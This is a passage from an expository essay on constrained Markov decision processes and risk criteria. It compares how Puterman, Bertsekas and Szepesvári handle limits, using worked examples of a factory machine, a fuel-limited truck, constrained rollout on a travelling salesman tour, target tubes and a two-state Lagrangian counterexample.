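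With only one constraint, the factory doesn't have to randomise. Ross shows that a round-robin policy is also optimal. The machine could run fast for one period and slow for two, then repeat. That averages (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.10 breakdowns per period and earns 22/3 ≈ 7.33, the same as randomising. The controller needs a little memory to track where it is in the cycle.

The balance rows start to matter when an action affects what happens next. Suppose a breakdown now puts the machine out of use for the whole of the following period, when it earns nothing. There are two states, working and broken, and three frequencies. The balance row for the broken state is

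x(repair) = 0.20x(fast) + 0.05x(slow),

and the row for the working state reduces to the same equation. If the machine uses its full allowance of 0.10 breakdowns a period, it spends 10% of periods under repair. The other rows then give x(fast) ≈ 0.367 and x(slow) ≈ 0.533. When the machine is working, it should therefore run fast with probability 0.367/0.9, or about 41%. The share is higher than before because the machine can't break down while it is under repair. Earnings come to 6.87 a period, compared with 5.71 for always running slow. There are three independent rows, three positive frequencies and one state in which the policy randomises.

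### Limits that hold on average

A policy can meet a limit on average even though some runs far exceed it. In the earlier example, the factory tossed two coins on the first morning and met its limit on average, but a quarter of runs had twice the permitted breakdown rate for ever. The policy from the linear program avoids this by running the machine fast at random in a third of periods, so the long-run breakdown rate settles at 0.10 on practically every run. Even so, about 26% of ten-period stretches will have two or more breakdowns.

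This reassurance depends on the MDP being unichain. In a multichain MDP, a policy can lead to several groups of states that the process never leaves, and which group it enters may be random. Kallenberg gives an example with three states. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per period, and the process never leaves it. From state 1 the policy must move to state 2 or state 3, and from state 3 it can either stay or move to state 2. The process starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. The expected share of time in state 2 must be between 1/4 and 1/2, inclusive.

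The planner wants to get as close to 1/2 as possible. Moving from state 1 to state 2 and always staying in state 3 gives a share of 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16, just short of the target. But if the policy has any fixed chance of leaving state 3, however small, the process eventually leaves, and the share jumps to 1. No stationary policy can reach 1/2. The optimal policy leaves state 3 with probability 1/9 in the first period and never afterwards, which adds 1/9 × 9/16 = 1/16 and brings the share to 1/2.

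Every run under this policy eventually stays in either state 2 or state 3 permanently. If state 2 were dangerous and the cap of one half were a safety limit, the policy would satisfy it even though half the runs would end up in permanent danger.

Kallenberg and Arie Hordijk solved the general problem, and *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* gives their algorithm. Kallenberg admits that the method is unattractive in practice, because it takes far too many calculations and produces policies that change over time. So the claim that constraints need no new theory is true of unichain problems but not of all average-reward problems. Puterman places section 8.9 right after linear programming for unichain models, and his chapter on multichain models, chapter 9, has no section on constraints.

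### Constraints in the discounted chapter

Kallenberg notes that constrained problems are much simpler to analyze with discounted rewards than with average rewards, and that a constrained discounted problem has a stationary optimal policy whenever some policy meets the limits. Section 6.9 of Puterman's book, on linear programming for discounted MDPs, is therefore a natural place for constraints. A first course would cover the chapter it is in, but constraints don't appear in the section's headings.

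Some lecturers have made the addition themselves. *Linear programming formulation*, a set of course notes based on Puterman's book, summarises the results of section 6.9 and then adds a constraint in a few lines. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of notes from Polytechnique Montréal, does the same. The only real change from the average-reward program is in the balance rows, which become

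Σ_a x(j, a) = (1 − γ)μ(j) + γ Σ_{s,a} p(j | s, a) x(s, a),

where μ(j) is the probability of starting in state j and x(s, a) now gives less weight to later visits. Because μ appears in the program, the best constrained policy can depend on where the process starts, whereas an unconstrained problem has a policy that is best from everywhere.

These notes are good evidence against Puterman's placement. A lecturer can add constraints to the discounted chapter in half a page, so a book of over 600 pages had room to do the same. In his defence, the book is partly a reference work, and a reader who already wants to impose a constraint will find the word in the table of contents, which is more help than Sutton and Barto's index offers.

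The bigger limitation is that linear programming needs a complete model, including every transition probability. A learner without a model can't write down the balance rows, and the factory would have to break its machine several times to estimate the 0.20. Puterman's method therefore handles constraints exactly, but only after the dangerous part of learning is over. The program also needs a balance row for every state, and *Linear Programming Methods* calls the approach impractical when there are many states or actions, even with techniques for large programs. That rules out many of the problems for which people use reinforcement learning.

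### The variance criterion

The last four pages of section 8.9 deal with risk. Suppose the planner wants steady rewards as well as high ones. If g is the average reward per period, the variance is

Σ_{s,a} (r(s, a) − g)² x(s, a) = Σ_{s,a} r(s, a)² x(s, a) − g².

The planner can subtract a multiple of the variance from g, or require a certain g and look for the policy with the lowest variance. Either way, the formula depends only on the state-action frequencies, which are already variables in the linear program. If the planner fixes g in advance, the variance is a linear function of the frequencies, so ordinary linear programming can minimise it.

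This variance measures how much the reward differs from one period to another, not how uncertain the total is. Suppose three processes each give a reward of 0 in half of all periods and 20 in the other half. The first alternates between the two amounts, the second tosses a fair coin each period, and the third has a 5% chance of switching amounts each period. All three have a mean of 10 and a variance of 100. Over 100 periods, the alternating process gives a total of exactly 1,000. The other two have the same expected total, but the standard deviation of the total is 100 for the coin-tossing process and about 415 for the switching one. The variance criterion treats all three as equal, although the difference would matter a great deal to someone who depended on the total.

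In the machine example, penalising variance would also give a planner an extra reason to run the machine fast all the time, which causes the most breakdowns. Always running fast earns 10 in every period, so its variance is zero, while the one-third mix has a variance of about 3.6 because earnings move between 6 and 10. The criterion is useful for someone who wants a smooth income, but it's a poor guide to safety unless the reward includes the harm.

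### Puterman and Chan's successor

Puterman and Timothy Chan, an engineering professor at the University of Toronto, have written a successor to the 1994 book. They had submitted it to Cambridge University Press by September 2025, according to the *Pre-Publication Notice* (2025) from CAIDA, an AI research centre at the University of British Columbia. The new book has chapters on partially observable MDPs, in which the decision maker can't see the state directly, and on approximation and simulation, which large problems require.

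None of the new book's eleven chapters is devoted to constraints, and neither the chapter titles nor Puterman and Chan's abstract mentions constraints or risk. The book may still cover these topics, since the chapter titles of the 1994 book didn't indicate section 8.9 either. The new book still has a chapter on average rewards and an appendix on linear programming, so a few pages on constraints would fit easily.

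Puterman and Chan explain some of their choices in the outline of an earlier draft of *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*. They wanted to prepare readers to start on current research, not to cover all the latest work. They left out continuous-time models, which had a chapter in Puterman's 1994 book, because these no longer seemed a major focus of research. By that test, the case for covering constraints is stronger than it was in 1994, because reinforcement learning researchers now study them.

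Puterman and Chan discuss risk briefly in the February 2022 draft of chapter 2, which is part of the book's core. They ask the reader to choose between a certain $100 and an even chance of $0 or $200, and give the square root of the money as a utility function that favours the certain $100. They add that a football coach might reasonably take risks when behind and avoid them when ahead. Like most of the literature, the book will focus on risk-neutral decision makers, who care only about the expected reward. Puterman and Chan warn that a policy optimal for one utility function may not be optimal for another.

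The utility functions they describe as common are additive, meaning that total utility is the sum of the utilities of each period's reward. This keeps the mathematics easy because the planner can replace each reward with its utility and use the usual Bellman equation. But like the variance criterion, an additive utility that treats every period alike can't distinguish the alternating process from the sticky one over a long run, since both produce rewards of 0 and 20 equally often.

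In an exercise at the end of the chapter, students simulate two policies 5,000 times, plot the totals, calculate the standard deviation and 95th percentile, and explain why anyone would be interested in these figures. Because the totals are rewards, the 95th percentile marks the start of the best 5% of runs, so a student worried about harm would want the 5th percentile instead. Students then compare the policies using the multiplicative utility e^{γR₁}e^{γR₂}, where γ is a constant and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards in the two periods. This equals e^{γ(R₁+R₂)}, an exponential utility of the total reward like the one underlying the certainty equivalent, except that a positive γ favours gambles.

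Puterman and Chan also assume that every reward is a single number. In their example, a fantasy game, the player can win a sword, a shield and a vial of magic potion. The player gives each item a value and is indifferent between any two collections with the same total. That is reasonable for treasure, but a player who insisted on having at least one shield would care whether a collection included one, whatever its total value. Similarly, a factory owner with a limit on breakdowns cares how many occur. Puterman and Chan mention rewards with several components only as a generalisation. Researchers are still working on such rewards, and *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) extends the linear programming approach to them.

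Another part of the draft would mislead a student who went on to study constraints. In a section titled "Randomized policies are not necessary", Puterman and Chan prove that randomising can't improve the expected reward in a one-period problem, because a weighted average of several numbers never exceeds the largest of them. This is correct when every action is allowed on its own. Under a limit on an average, though, the planner may be able to take the action with the largest reward only some of the time. Puterman and Chan do say that deterministic policies are enough for most criteria, not all, and they mention that linear programming uses randomised ones. But a student who applied the section's title to the factory would compare the two deterministic policies, reject "always fast", and settle for earning 6 a period instead of 7.33.

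## Bertsekas makes constraints part of the control problem

Bertsekas's books include limits in the statement of the control problem. Control engineers usually know some of these limits before they know anything about the best policy. For example, a valve opens only so far, a tank holds only so much, and a drone must stay above the ground. Bertsekas trained in this tradition and received a doctorate in system science from MIT in 1971, according to MIT News. He mostly looks for policies that never break a limit, whereas Puterman's linear program caps the average amount of some harm that a policy causes.

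There are two good arguments for Bertsekas's approach. First, if a vessel bursts above a certain pressure, no amount of extra output makes up for it. Stating the limit as a constraint spares the designer from guessing how large a penalty would be enough to rule out exceeding it. Second, a planner with a model can check an action before taking it, so the limit holds from the first step. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example, the agent learns where the cliff is by falling off it, which a planner with a map of the grid would not need to do.

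### The control set U(x)

In Bertsekas's notation, the system moves according to

x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),

where x_k is the state at stage k, u_k is the control and w_k is a random disturbance. The planner picks u_k from the set U_k(x_k). If g_k is the cost of a stage, the lowest expected cost from stage k onwards satisfies

J_k(x) = min_{u ∈ U_k(x)} E[ g_k(x, u, w) + J_{k+1}(f_k(x, u, w)) ].

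The limit appears only underneath the "min", and a smaller control set even saves work, since the planner has fewer controls to compare.

One of the first worked examples in volume I of *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control* has a limit of this kind. A shop has room for two units of stock and orders more before it knows the day's demand. With nothing in stock it can order 0, 1 or 2 units, with one unit it can order 0 or 1, and with two it can't order any. Demand is random but can only lower the stock, so the stock never exceeds two units on any run.

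### A budget as part of the state

Bertsekas handles a limit on a whole trip, such as a truck's fuel allowance, by state augmentation, which means adding to the state whatever the planner needs to remember. For the truck, that is the remaining fuel, z. Each control lowers z by the fuel it burns, and the planner rules out any control that would make z negative.

Suppose the truck has three legs to drive and 4 units of fuel. On each leg it can take a fast road, which burns 2 units, or a slow road, which burns 1. The driver wants to finish in as few hours as possible.

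| Leg | Fast road | Slow road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 3 | 2 hours | 6 hours |

The planner works backwards from the last leg, which takes 2 hours with 2 units left and 6 hours with 1 unit. If the truck starts the second leg with 3 units, the slow road gives a total of 5 + 2 = 7 hours and the fast road 4 + 6 = 10, so the slow road is better. If it starts the second leg with only 2 units, the fast road would empty the tank and strand it before the last leg. It must then take the slow road on both legs, for a total of 5 + 6 = 11 hours.

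On the first leg, the fast road gives a total of 3 + 11 = 14 hours and the slow road gives 5 + 7 = 12, so the best plan is slow, slow, fast. A planner who ignored fuel would always choose the fast road, because it is quicker on every leg, and would run out of fuel after two legs.

This is ordinary dynamic programming on a larger set of states, so it has an optimal policy that never randomises. The factory in Puterman's setting had to mix its two speeds because its limit applied to an average, whereas the truck's limit applies to every trip and the fuel gauge shows how much of it remains. If fuel use were random, the planner would have to allow for the most fuel each leg could use. Augmentation doesn't help with limits that no policy can guarantee to meet, such as a limit of one breakdown in any ten periods at the factory.

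The drawback of augmentation is that it multiplies the number of states. A truck with 1,000 possible positions and 100 fuel levels has 100,000 states, and a second budget with 100 levels brings that to 10 million.

### Constrained rollout

For problems too large to solve exactly, Bertsekas's favourite tool is rollout, which starts from a rule of thumb and improves it by looking ahead. He calls the rule the base heuristic. It has to be able to complete a plan from any point, but it needn't do so well. In the constrained version, the planner repeats four steps until the plan is complete:

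1. List the controls available at the current state.
2. For each control, let the base heuristic finish the plan from the state it leads to.
3. Discard every control whose completed plan, including the steps already taken, breaks the constraint.
4. Apply the control whose completed plan has the lowest cost among those that remain.

Bertsekas's lecture slides, *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), illustrate this with a travelling salesman who wants the cheapest tour subject to a safety constraint. The salesman starts in city A, visits B, C and D once each and returns to A. Each tour has a travel cost and a safety cost, and the safety cost can't exceed 10. The costs in the table below are invented and depend on the direction of travel.

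| Tour | Travel cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDA | 30 | 8 |
| ABDCA | 19 | 9 |
| ACBDA | 24 | 9 |
| ACDBA | 21 | 10 |
| ADBCA | 20 | 13 |
| ADCBA | 17 | 12 |

The base heuristic visits the remaining cities in alphabetical order. Alone, it produces ABCDA, which is safe but costs 30. Rollout starts by trying each first city. Going to B gives ABCDA again, going to C gives ACBDA at a cost of 24, and going to D gives ADBCA at a cost of 20. ADBCA has a safety cost of 13, so the planner discards it and goes to C. From there, going to B would give ACBDA at 24, and going to D would give ACDBA at 21 with a safety cost of exactly 10. The planner goes to D and completes that tour.

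This is much better than 30, but the best safe tour is ABDCA, at 19. Rollout missed it because the alphabetical rule completes "A then B" badly, which made B look like a poor first move.

*Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (Bertsekas, 2020) gives conditions under which rollout meets the constraint and has a cost no higher than the base heuristic's. The heuristic's plan from the starting state must meet the constraint. The heuristic must also be sequentially consistent, meaning that if it restarts partway along one of its own plans, it produces the rest of the same plan, as the alphabetical rule does.

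These conditions are enough because, before each move, the planner already has a complete plan that meets the constraint, the one that justified its last move. By consistency, the next move in that plan is among the options and leads to the same plan again. So at least one option always remains after the third step, and the best of those remaining has a cost no higher than the current plan's. In the example, the cost of that plan fell from 30 to 24 to 21.

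A weaker condition, sequential improvement, is also enough. It requires that at each point the best allowed option has a cost no higher than that of the heuristic's completion from there. For heuristics that don't meet this condition either, Bertsekas gives a "fortified" version of rollout, which stores the best complete plan found so far and follows it unless it finds a lower-cost plan that also meets the constraint.

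The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A heuristic that visits the remaining cities in reverse alphabetical order starts with ADCBA, which is unsafe, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Rollout with that heuristic still finds ABDCA, the best safe tour, but only by luck. A planner who must avoid failure needs a safe heuristic to start from. Many organisations already have one, since their current practice can serve as the heuristic.

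All this assumes that the outcome of each control is known exactly. If disturbances are possible, Bertsekas has the planner keep only the controls that are guaranteed to meet the constraint and compare them by their worst-case costs. The fortified version's guarantee still holds as long as the heuristic's initial plan meets the constraint under every possible disturbance. Suppose roadworks could add 1 to the safety cost of any tour. ACDBA's safety cost could then reach 11, which is above the limit, so the planner chooses ACBDA, at a cost of 24 instead of 21.

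### Predictive control and doomed states

Engineers use model predictive control (MPC) to run chemical plants and many other systems. At each step, the controller computes the best sequence of controls for the next few steps, subject to all the constraints, and applies only the first control. It then observes the new state and plans again. Bertsekas treats MPC as a close relative of rollout and explains both with the same framework.

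Limits on the state cause a difficulty here that limits on the control don't. A state can be within its limits and still have no future that stays within them. One small system on Bertsekas's 2021 slides shows how this happens:

x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, with |u_k| ≤ 1.

Without control, the state doubles at each step, and the control can push it back by at most 1. The state must stay between −2 and 2. From x = 1, the strongest push gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the controller can hold the state there forever. From x = 1.1, the strongest push gives 1.2, then 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. So even at 1.1, well inside the limits, the system is certain to break them within four steps. A controller that looked only two or three steps ahead would not detect this.

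Bertsekas deals with this through a target tube, a sequence of sets, one for each stage, in which the state must stay. The tube must be reachable, meaning that from every state in one set, some permitted control leads into the next. The planner finds the largest such tube by working backwards from the end. The final set is everything between −2 and 2. One stage earlier, the state must be within 1.5 of zero, because 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2. Before that, it must be within 1.25, then 1.125, and the bound approaches 1. With a long horizon, the real limit is therefore 1 rather than the stated 2. If the planner replaces the stated limit with this smaller set, a feasible control exists at every step.

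This is the repeated removal of forbidden states again, but for continuous states, which nobody can list one by one.

The other way to guarantee feasibility is to require every plan to end at a safe resting point, such as x = 0. Bertsekas's constrained controllability condition requires that, from every permitted state, some sequence of ℓ controls reaches that point without breaking a limit. By the same argument as for rollout, a planner that has one such plan will have another at the next step, because it can follow the rest of the old plan and then stay at rest.

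However, a planner can fail to find a plan from a safe state if the number of steps ℓ is too small. The example system can reach zero in one step only from states within 0.5 of zero, in two steps from within 0.75, and in three from within 0.875. From 0.9, which is also safe, it needs four steps (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0), so a planner with ℓ = 3 would find no plan.

In systems with many dimensions, the largest reachable tube can be very hard to compute, but an existing controller can provide a substitute that is easier to compute. The rule u = −1.5x halves the state at each step and keeps the control within its limit as long as x is within 2/3 of zero. Under this rule, a system that starts in that region never leaves it, though the region is smaller than the true safe set. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (2021) proves that rollout still improves on a base policy when the planner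 uses that policy's costs only within a set that the policy never leaves. The result holds for systems with no disturbances and nonnegative stage costs, and the paper extends it to constraints on a whole trajectory.

### The worst case

Target tubes matter more when disturbances can push the system about. Bertsekas was among the first researchers to study control when the planner knows only the range of the disturbances and not their probabilities, according to IEEE CSS's *Dimitri P. Bertsekas*, a biography from the IEEE Control Systems Society. Volume I covers this as a set-membership description of uncertainty. The planner prepares for the worst by replacing the expected value with a maximum:

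J_k(x) = min_{u ∈ U_k(x)} max_{w ∈ W_k(x, u)} [ g_k(x, u, w) + J_{k+1}(f_k(x, u, w)) ],

where W_k(x, u) is the set of disturbances that could occur. This is minimax control. To find a safe tube, the planner sets the cost to 0 inside the target sets and 1 outside them. The states with a worst-case cost of 0 are then exactly the ones from which some policy can guarantee safety.

If a gust of up to 0.2 in either direction can hit the example system after the controller acts, the safe region shrinks from 1 to 0.8, because 2 × 0.8 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.8. With gusts of up to 0.5 it shrinks to 0.5. With stronger gusts there is no safe region, because a single gust could carry the state out of any region small enough for the controller to hold. An engineer who learns this before building the system can fit a stronger actuator or put up a windbreak.

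The worst case is a poor guide when it is equally bad for every option. The factory's machine can break down at either speed, so a planner who prepares for the worst expects a breakdown in every period and ignores the difference between a probability of 0.20 and one of 0.05. If the planner's cost counts only breakdowns, the planner rates the two speeds equally. If it also includes earnings, the planner prefers to run the machine fast. Puterman's limit on an average is more useful here.

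Rollout also works for minimax problems. For each control, the planner finds the sequence of disturbances that would produce the highest cost if a base policy took over afterwards, then chooses the control with the lowest worst-case cost. Bertsekas points out that the base policy must be a policy with a response for every state the disturbances could produce, not just a heuristic. The resulting policy has a worst-case cost no higher than the base policy's. This guarantee no longer holds if the planner stops the calculation early and uses an estimate of later costs.

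*Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas and Li, 2025) covers minimax rollout in the same lecture as computer chess, where the opponent's moves take the place of the disturbances. The method suits chess well because the opponent is trying to do the most damage. When the disturbances are things like wind and roadworks, which aren't chosen to cause harm, preparing for the worst case will often mean giving up performance to guard against something very unlikely.

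### Exponential cost

Risk in the sense of a spread of outcomes gets much less space. In volume I, it comes up in an exercise at the end of chapter 1, where the planner minimises the expected value of exp(total cost) instead of the expected total. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the planner can still work backwards one stage at a time:

J_k(x) = min_{u ∈ U_k(x)} E[ exp(g_k(x, u, w)) J_{k+1}(f_k(x, u, w)) ],

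starting from the exponential of the final cost. If the stage cost doesn't depend on the disturbance, taking logarithms gives a form closer to the usual one:

V_k(x) = min_{u ∈ U_k(x)} { g_k(x, u) + ln E[ exp(V_{k+1}(f_k(x, u, w))) ] }.

The only change from ordinary dynamic programming is that the planner exponentiates future costs, averages them, and then takes the logarithm of the average. This is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, with costs in place of rewards and t = 1.

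This criterion is sensitive to a kind of risk that the variance criterion in Puterman's section 8.9 misses. In two-period versions of the processes that the variance criterion couldn't distinguish, each period has a cost of 0 or 2 and the expected total is 2. The logarithm of the expected exponential of the total cost is 2 for the alternating process, about 2.87 for the coin-tossing process and about 3.33 for the process that never switches. A cautious planner would rank them in the same order, from best to worst.

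The exercise is a short introduction to risk, since a student who can derive the usual recursion can derive this one in a few lines. But the results depend on the units. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies every cost by 100, which makes the planner much more averse to risk unless it rescales the exponent. A planner who wants to cap the chance of a disaster at, say, 1% also can't get the right scale directly from the formula.

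### Where the topics stand

| Topic | *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control*, volume I | *A Course in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Control set U(x) | Chapter 1, main text | Chapter 1, main text |
| State augmentation | Chapter 1, main text | Chapter 1, main text |
| Limits on a whole path | Chapter 2, as constrained shortest paths | Section 2.5, as constrained rollout |
| Predictive control | Chapter 6, on approximate methods | Chapter 1, main text |
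| Minimax control | Chapter 1, main text | Section 2.12 |
| Exponential cost | Chapter 1, exercise | Not in the chapter outline |

The largest change is in predictive control. The older book doesn't cover it until a late chapter on approximations, but Bertsekas describes the opening chapter of the 2025 textbook as a foundation for developing predictive control. Since that chapter is the core of the textbook, even a short course based on the book would cover hard limits on controls and a method that can respect limits on states. His 2019 book, *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, also has a section on target tubes and the controllability condition, directly after its section introducing predictive control.

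Constrained rollout comes later in the 2025 book, in the part from which instructors choose topics, although Bertsekas's own course that year reached it in the sixth of twelve lectures. Minimax control has moved from the first chapter to near the end of the second. Bertsekas spends far more space on keeping a system within limits than on how its costs vary from run to run. That emphasis makes sense for an engineer who mainly worries about a system leaving its safe range, but it is less helpful to an investor or a hospital.

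### Learning without a reliable model

All of these guarantees depend on the model. Suppose that the controller in the earlier example uses a model in which the state doubles at each step, when it actually triples. At x = 0.8, the controller applies the strongest push, which the model predicts will bring the state to 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, but the state reaches 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. From there, even the strongest push leads to 4.2 − 1 = 3.2, outside the limit of 2. The controller acted correctly under its model, but the violation was unavoidable before it had any evidence that the model was wrong.

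Bertsekas covers systems that the planner doesn't fully know. *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) puts adaptive control and problems with changing parameters in the same lecture as predictive control. A section of the 2025 book applies rollout to adaptive control by treating the unknown parameter as a hidden part of the state. The planner assigns a probability to each candidate model, updates these probabilities as it observes the system, and chooses controls that do well on average across the candidates.

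A control can do well on average across the possible models and still be disastrous under an unlikely one, so a safe learner would have to respect the limits under every model it hasn't yet ruled out. In the example, a state that triples is controllable only within 0.5 of zero, so a controller that can't tell doubling from tripling should stay within 0.5. It can still learn safely in that range. From x = 0.3, a push of −0.6 leads to 0 if the state doubles and to 0.3 if it triples. Both results are safe, and one observation is enough to identify the right model. If the state only doubles, the controller can then use the full range up to 1.

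This small experiment is safe exploration. It needs only a set of possible models, a worst-case guarantee and a plan that the controller revises at each step, all of which Bertsekas already teaches. But his outline of the 2025 book lists no section that combines them for a learner that could cause harm while finding out how its system works. Others have taught the combination. *RL and MPC*, a lecture by Gros (2025), an engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, has one part on using predictive control for safe reinforcement learning and another on using it for exploration.

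Bertsekas's omission is easier to understand because his methods do most of their training offline, often by simulation, as the chess program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. During use, the planner improves on the trained policy by looking ahead with the model. The omission matters most for systems that have no good simulator, where the engineer would have to collect data without a tube or a reliable model for judging which experiments are safe.

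## Szepesvári holds that constrained problems differ but simpler ones come first

Bertsekas's guarantees depend on a reliable model. Szepesvári's *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) is mostly about learners that don't have one, but it doesn't discuss how such a learner could respect a limit. In a long blog post on constrained MDPs in March 2020, Szepesvári concluded that they are a different kind of problem and that researchers should usually give priority to simpler problems.

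### The 2010 book

Szepesvári uses the word "constraints" twice in the main text of the book, once to define the value of an action and once to explain that he had no space for more topics. The book covers neither constrained MDPs nor safe exploration. Its further reading list includes two references on risk, a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger and a 2002 paper by Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn. Szepesvári uses "dangerous" to describe switching abruptly to a new policy because of poor value estimates, since the algorithm may struggle to recover.

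The book still has some useful tools for handling constraints. In its first example, a shop orders stock every evening. If it has 7 units and room for 10, an order for 5 wouldn't fit, so the model cuts the order to 3. Szepesvári says a modeller can always map forbidden actions to permitted ones like this, or can give each state its own set of permitted actions if the mapping would be unnatural. The safety filter he describes in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* works in much the same way, sitting between the learner and the world and changing unsafe actions before they take effect. The learner can then treat the filter as part of its environment and simply maximise reward, but the designer has the hard job of building the filter.

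Another example in the book is more closely related to risk. A gambler stakes part of her money in each round and wants to reach a target sum. The reward is 1 when she reaches it and 0 otherwise, so her expected total reward is the probability of success. A designer could measure the chance of a disaster in the same way, and Szepesvári mentions that value estimation can predict the failure of a power grid.

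But an objective based on a probability doesn't necessarily make a learner cautious. Suppose the gambler has $50, wants $100 and wins each round with probability 0.4. Staking everything at once gives her a 40% chance of success, while staking $1 at a time gives her a chance of about one in 640 million.

The book's treatment of exploration has even less to do with safety. Szepesvári writes that when a learner only has to find a good action by the end of its training, the rewards along the way "do not matter". The learner keeps an upper and a lower bound on each action's average reward, and drops an action when its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. Suppose a learner has two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, a budget of 1,000 tries and a 5% allowance for error. If one action is worse by 0.5 on average, the learner will try it about 90 times before dropping it. Trying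 the worse action that often may be acceptable when choosing advertisements, but not when choosing doses of a drug.

Other learners in the book try to earn as much reward as possible while they learn. For UCRL2, one of the main algorithms, the bound on lost reward grows with the diameter of the MDP, which is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another for the hardest pair of states. If a learner can permanently wreck its machine, it can never return to a working state, so the diameter is infinite. Szepesvári says that the bound is useless in such cases, and that the only algorithm known at the time to have a bound for them needs some information about the MDP in advance.

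### An example with two states

By 2020, Szepesvári thought that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives. A government may want to slow the spread of a virus while protecting the economy, and a driverless car has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, he asks whether one objective could replace several, and begins with a very small MDP.

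Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. On the right, the only action is to stay, which earns 1 under both the main reward r₀ and the constrained reward r₁. On the left, staying earns 0 under both, while moving right earns 1 under r₀ but −1 under r₁. The expected value of r₁ must be at least 0. Szepesvári sets the discount rate to 0 to simplify the arithmetic, so only the first step counts.

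Suppose the process starts on the left with probability 0.75, and let p be the probability that the policy stays there. Then

expected r₀ = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25,

expected r₁ = −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25.

The policy meets the limit only if p is at least 2/3. Staying more often lowers r₀, so the best p is 2/3, which earns 0.5. Always moving would earn 1 but break the limit, and always staying would earn only 0.25.

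The best p changes with the starting distribution:

| Chance of starting on the left | Best chance of staying there | Expected r₀ | Expected r₀ if the policy always stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No policy is best in every row, although an ordinary discounted MDP would have one that is. This is because runs that start on the right earn a surplus of r₁, which the policy can use for runs that start on the left. When more runs start on the left, there is less surplus to share among them.

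This is a problem when such a limit is used for safety. If r₁ measured patients' health, good results in one group would allow harm to another. A planner could prevent this by applying the limit separately from each starting state, and in this example always staying would then be best. Szepesvári describes a robotics paper from DeepMind that imposes limits from many starting states at once. He notes that policies may then need memory to avoid losing too much performance.

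The example also shows that an optimal policy may have to randomise, which Szepesvári thinks is hard to get people to accept in practice. If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable and how to explain the result. Software can make its random choices repeatable, but that doesn't explain them. However, requiring a deterministic policy halves the reward in the table's middle three rows. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) also shows that checking what such policies can achieve is computationally hard even with two objectives.

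### Policies without memory are enough

For any given starting distribution, a policy gains nothing from remembering the past. Szepesvári proves this with the occupancy measure, a discounted version of Puterman's state-action frequencies:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(S_t = s, A_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. The proof has three steps:

1. The expected discounted total of any reward r is Σ_{s,a} ν(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same total for the objective and for every constraint.
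2. Take any policy, however much it remembers, and turn its occupancy measure into a stationary policy π′ with the same division as in Puterman's linear program, π′(a | s) = ν(s, a)/ν(s), where ν(s) is the sum of ν(s, a) over the actions.
3. The original policy's visits satisfy ν(s) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} ν(s′) P′(s | s′), where P′ gives the odds of moving from one state to the next under π′. The visits of π′ satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. So the two policies have the same occupancy measure.

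The proof covers only expected totals. The factory's policy of tossing two coins on the first morning has the same occupancy measure as a stationary policy that tosses them again every period. The two policies are therefore equivalent in the proof, although only the first leaves a quarter of runs permanently above the limit. The proof also doesn't apply to objectives such as CVaR, which depend on more than expected totals.

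In one case, a limit on an average constrains every run. Suppose the reward is −1 in forbidden states and 0 everywhere else, and the expected total must be at least 0. No run can score above 0 to make up for another, so the policy has to avoid the forbidden states with probability 1. Szepesvári includes this construction in his notes. It works with any positive discount factor, but he sets the discount factor for this reward to 0, which would count only the first step.

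### The right price is not enough

A Lagrange multiplier λ can replace the limit by combining the two rewards into one, r₀ + λr₁, which gives an ordinary MDP. Szepesvári calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to think that solving this MDP with the optimal λ also solves the constrained problem.

In the two-state example, moving from left to right earns 1 − λ under the merged reward, and staying earns 0. If λ is below 1, the best policy always moves and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it always stays and, from the 0.75 start, earns half of what it could. The optimal multiplier is 1, which makes the two actions equally good, so every value of p is optimal, including those for always moving and always staying. An algorithm that returns a deterministic policy will return one of those two bad policies.

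The Lagrange multiplier also does not determine how to mix the actions. It is 1 for every starting probability between 0.5 and 1, although the best p goes from 0 to 1 over that range.

Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move with equal probability, she breaks even whatever she does. She could always play rock, but Bob could then switch to paper. Only a uniformly random strategy gives him nothing to exploit. The constrained problem has the same structure, with the policy as one player and the price as the other. If the policy always moves right, the price can go up without limit. A solution must be a best response to the current price and must not look worse at any other price.

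Hayes and Rădulescu (2022) describe a similar method as the usual approach in reinforcement learning. Designers combine their objectives in a fixed weighted sum and adjust the weights over repeated trials. In the two-state example, adjusting the weights would never single out the policy that stays with probability 2/3.

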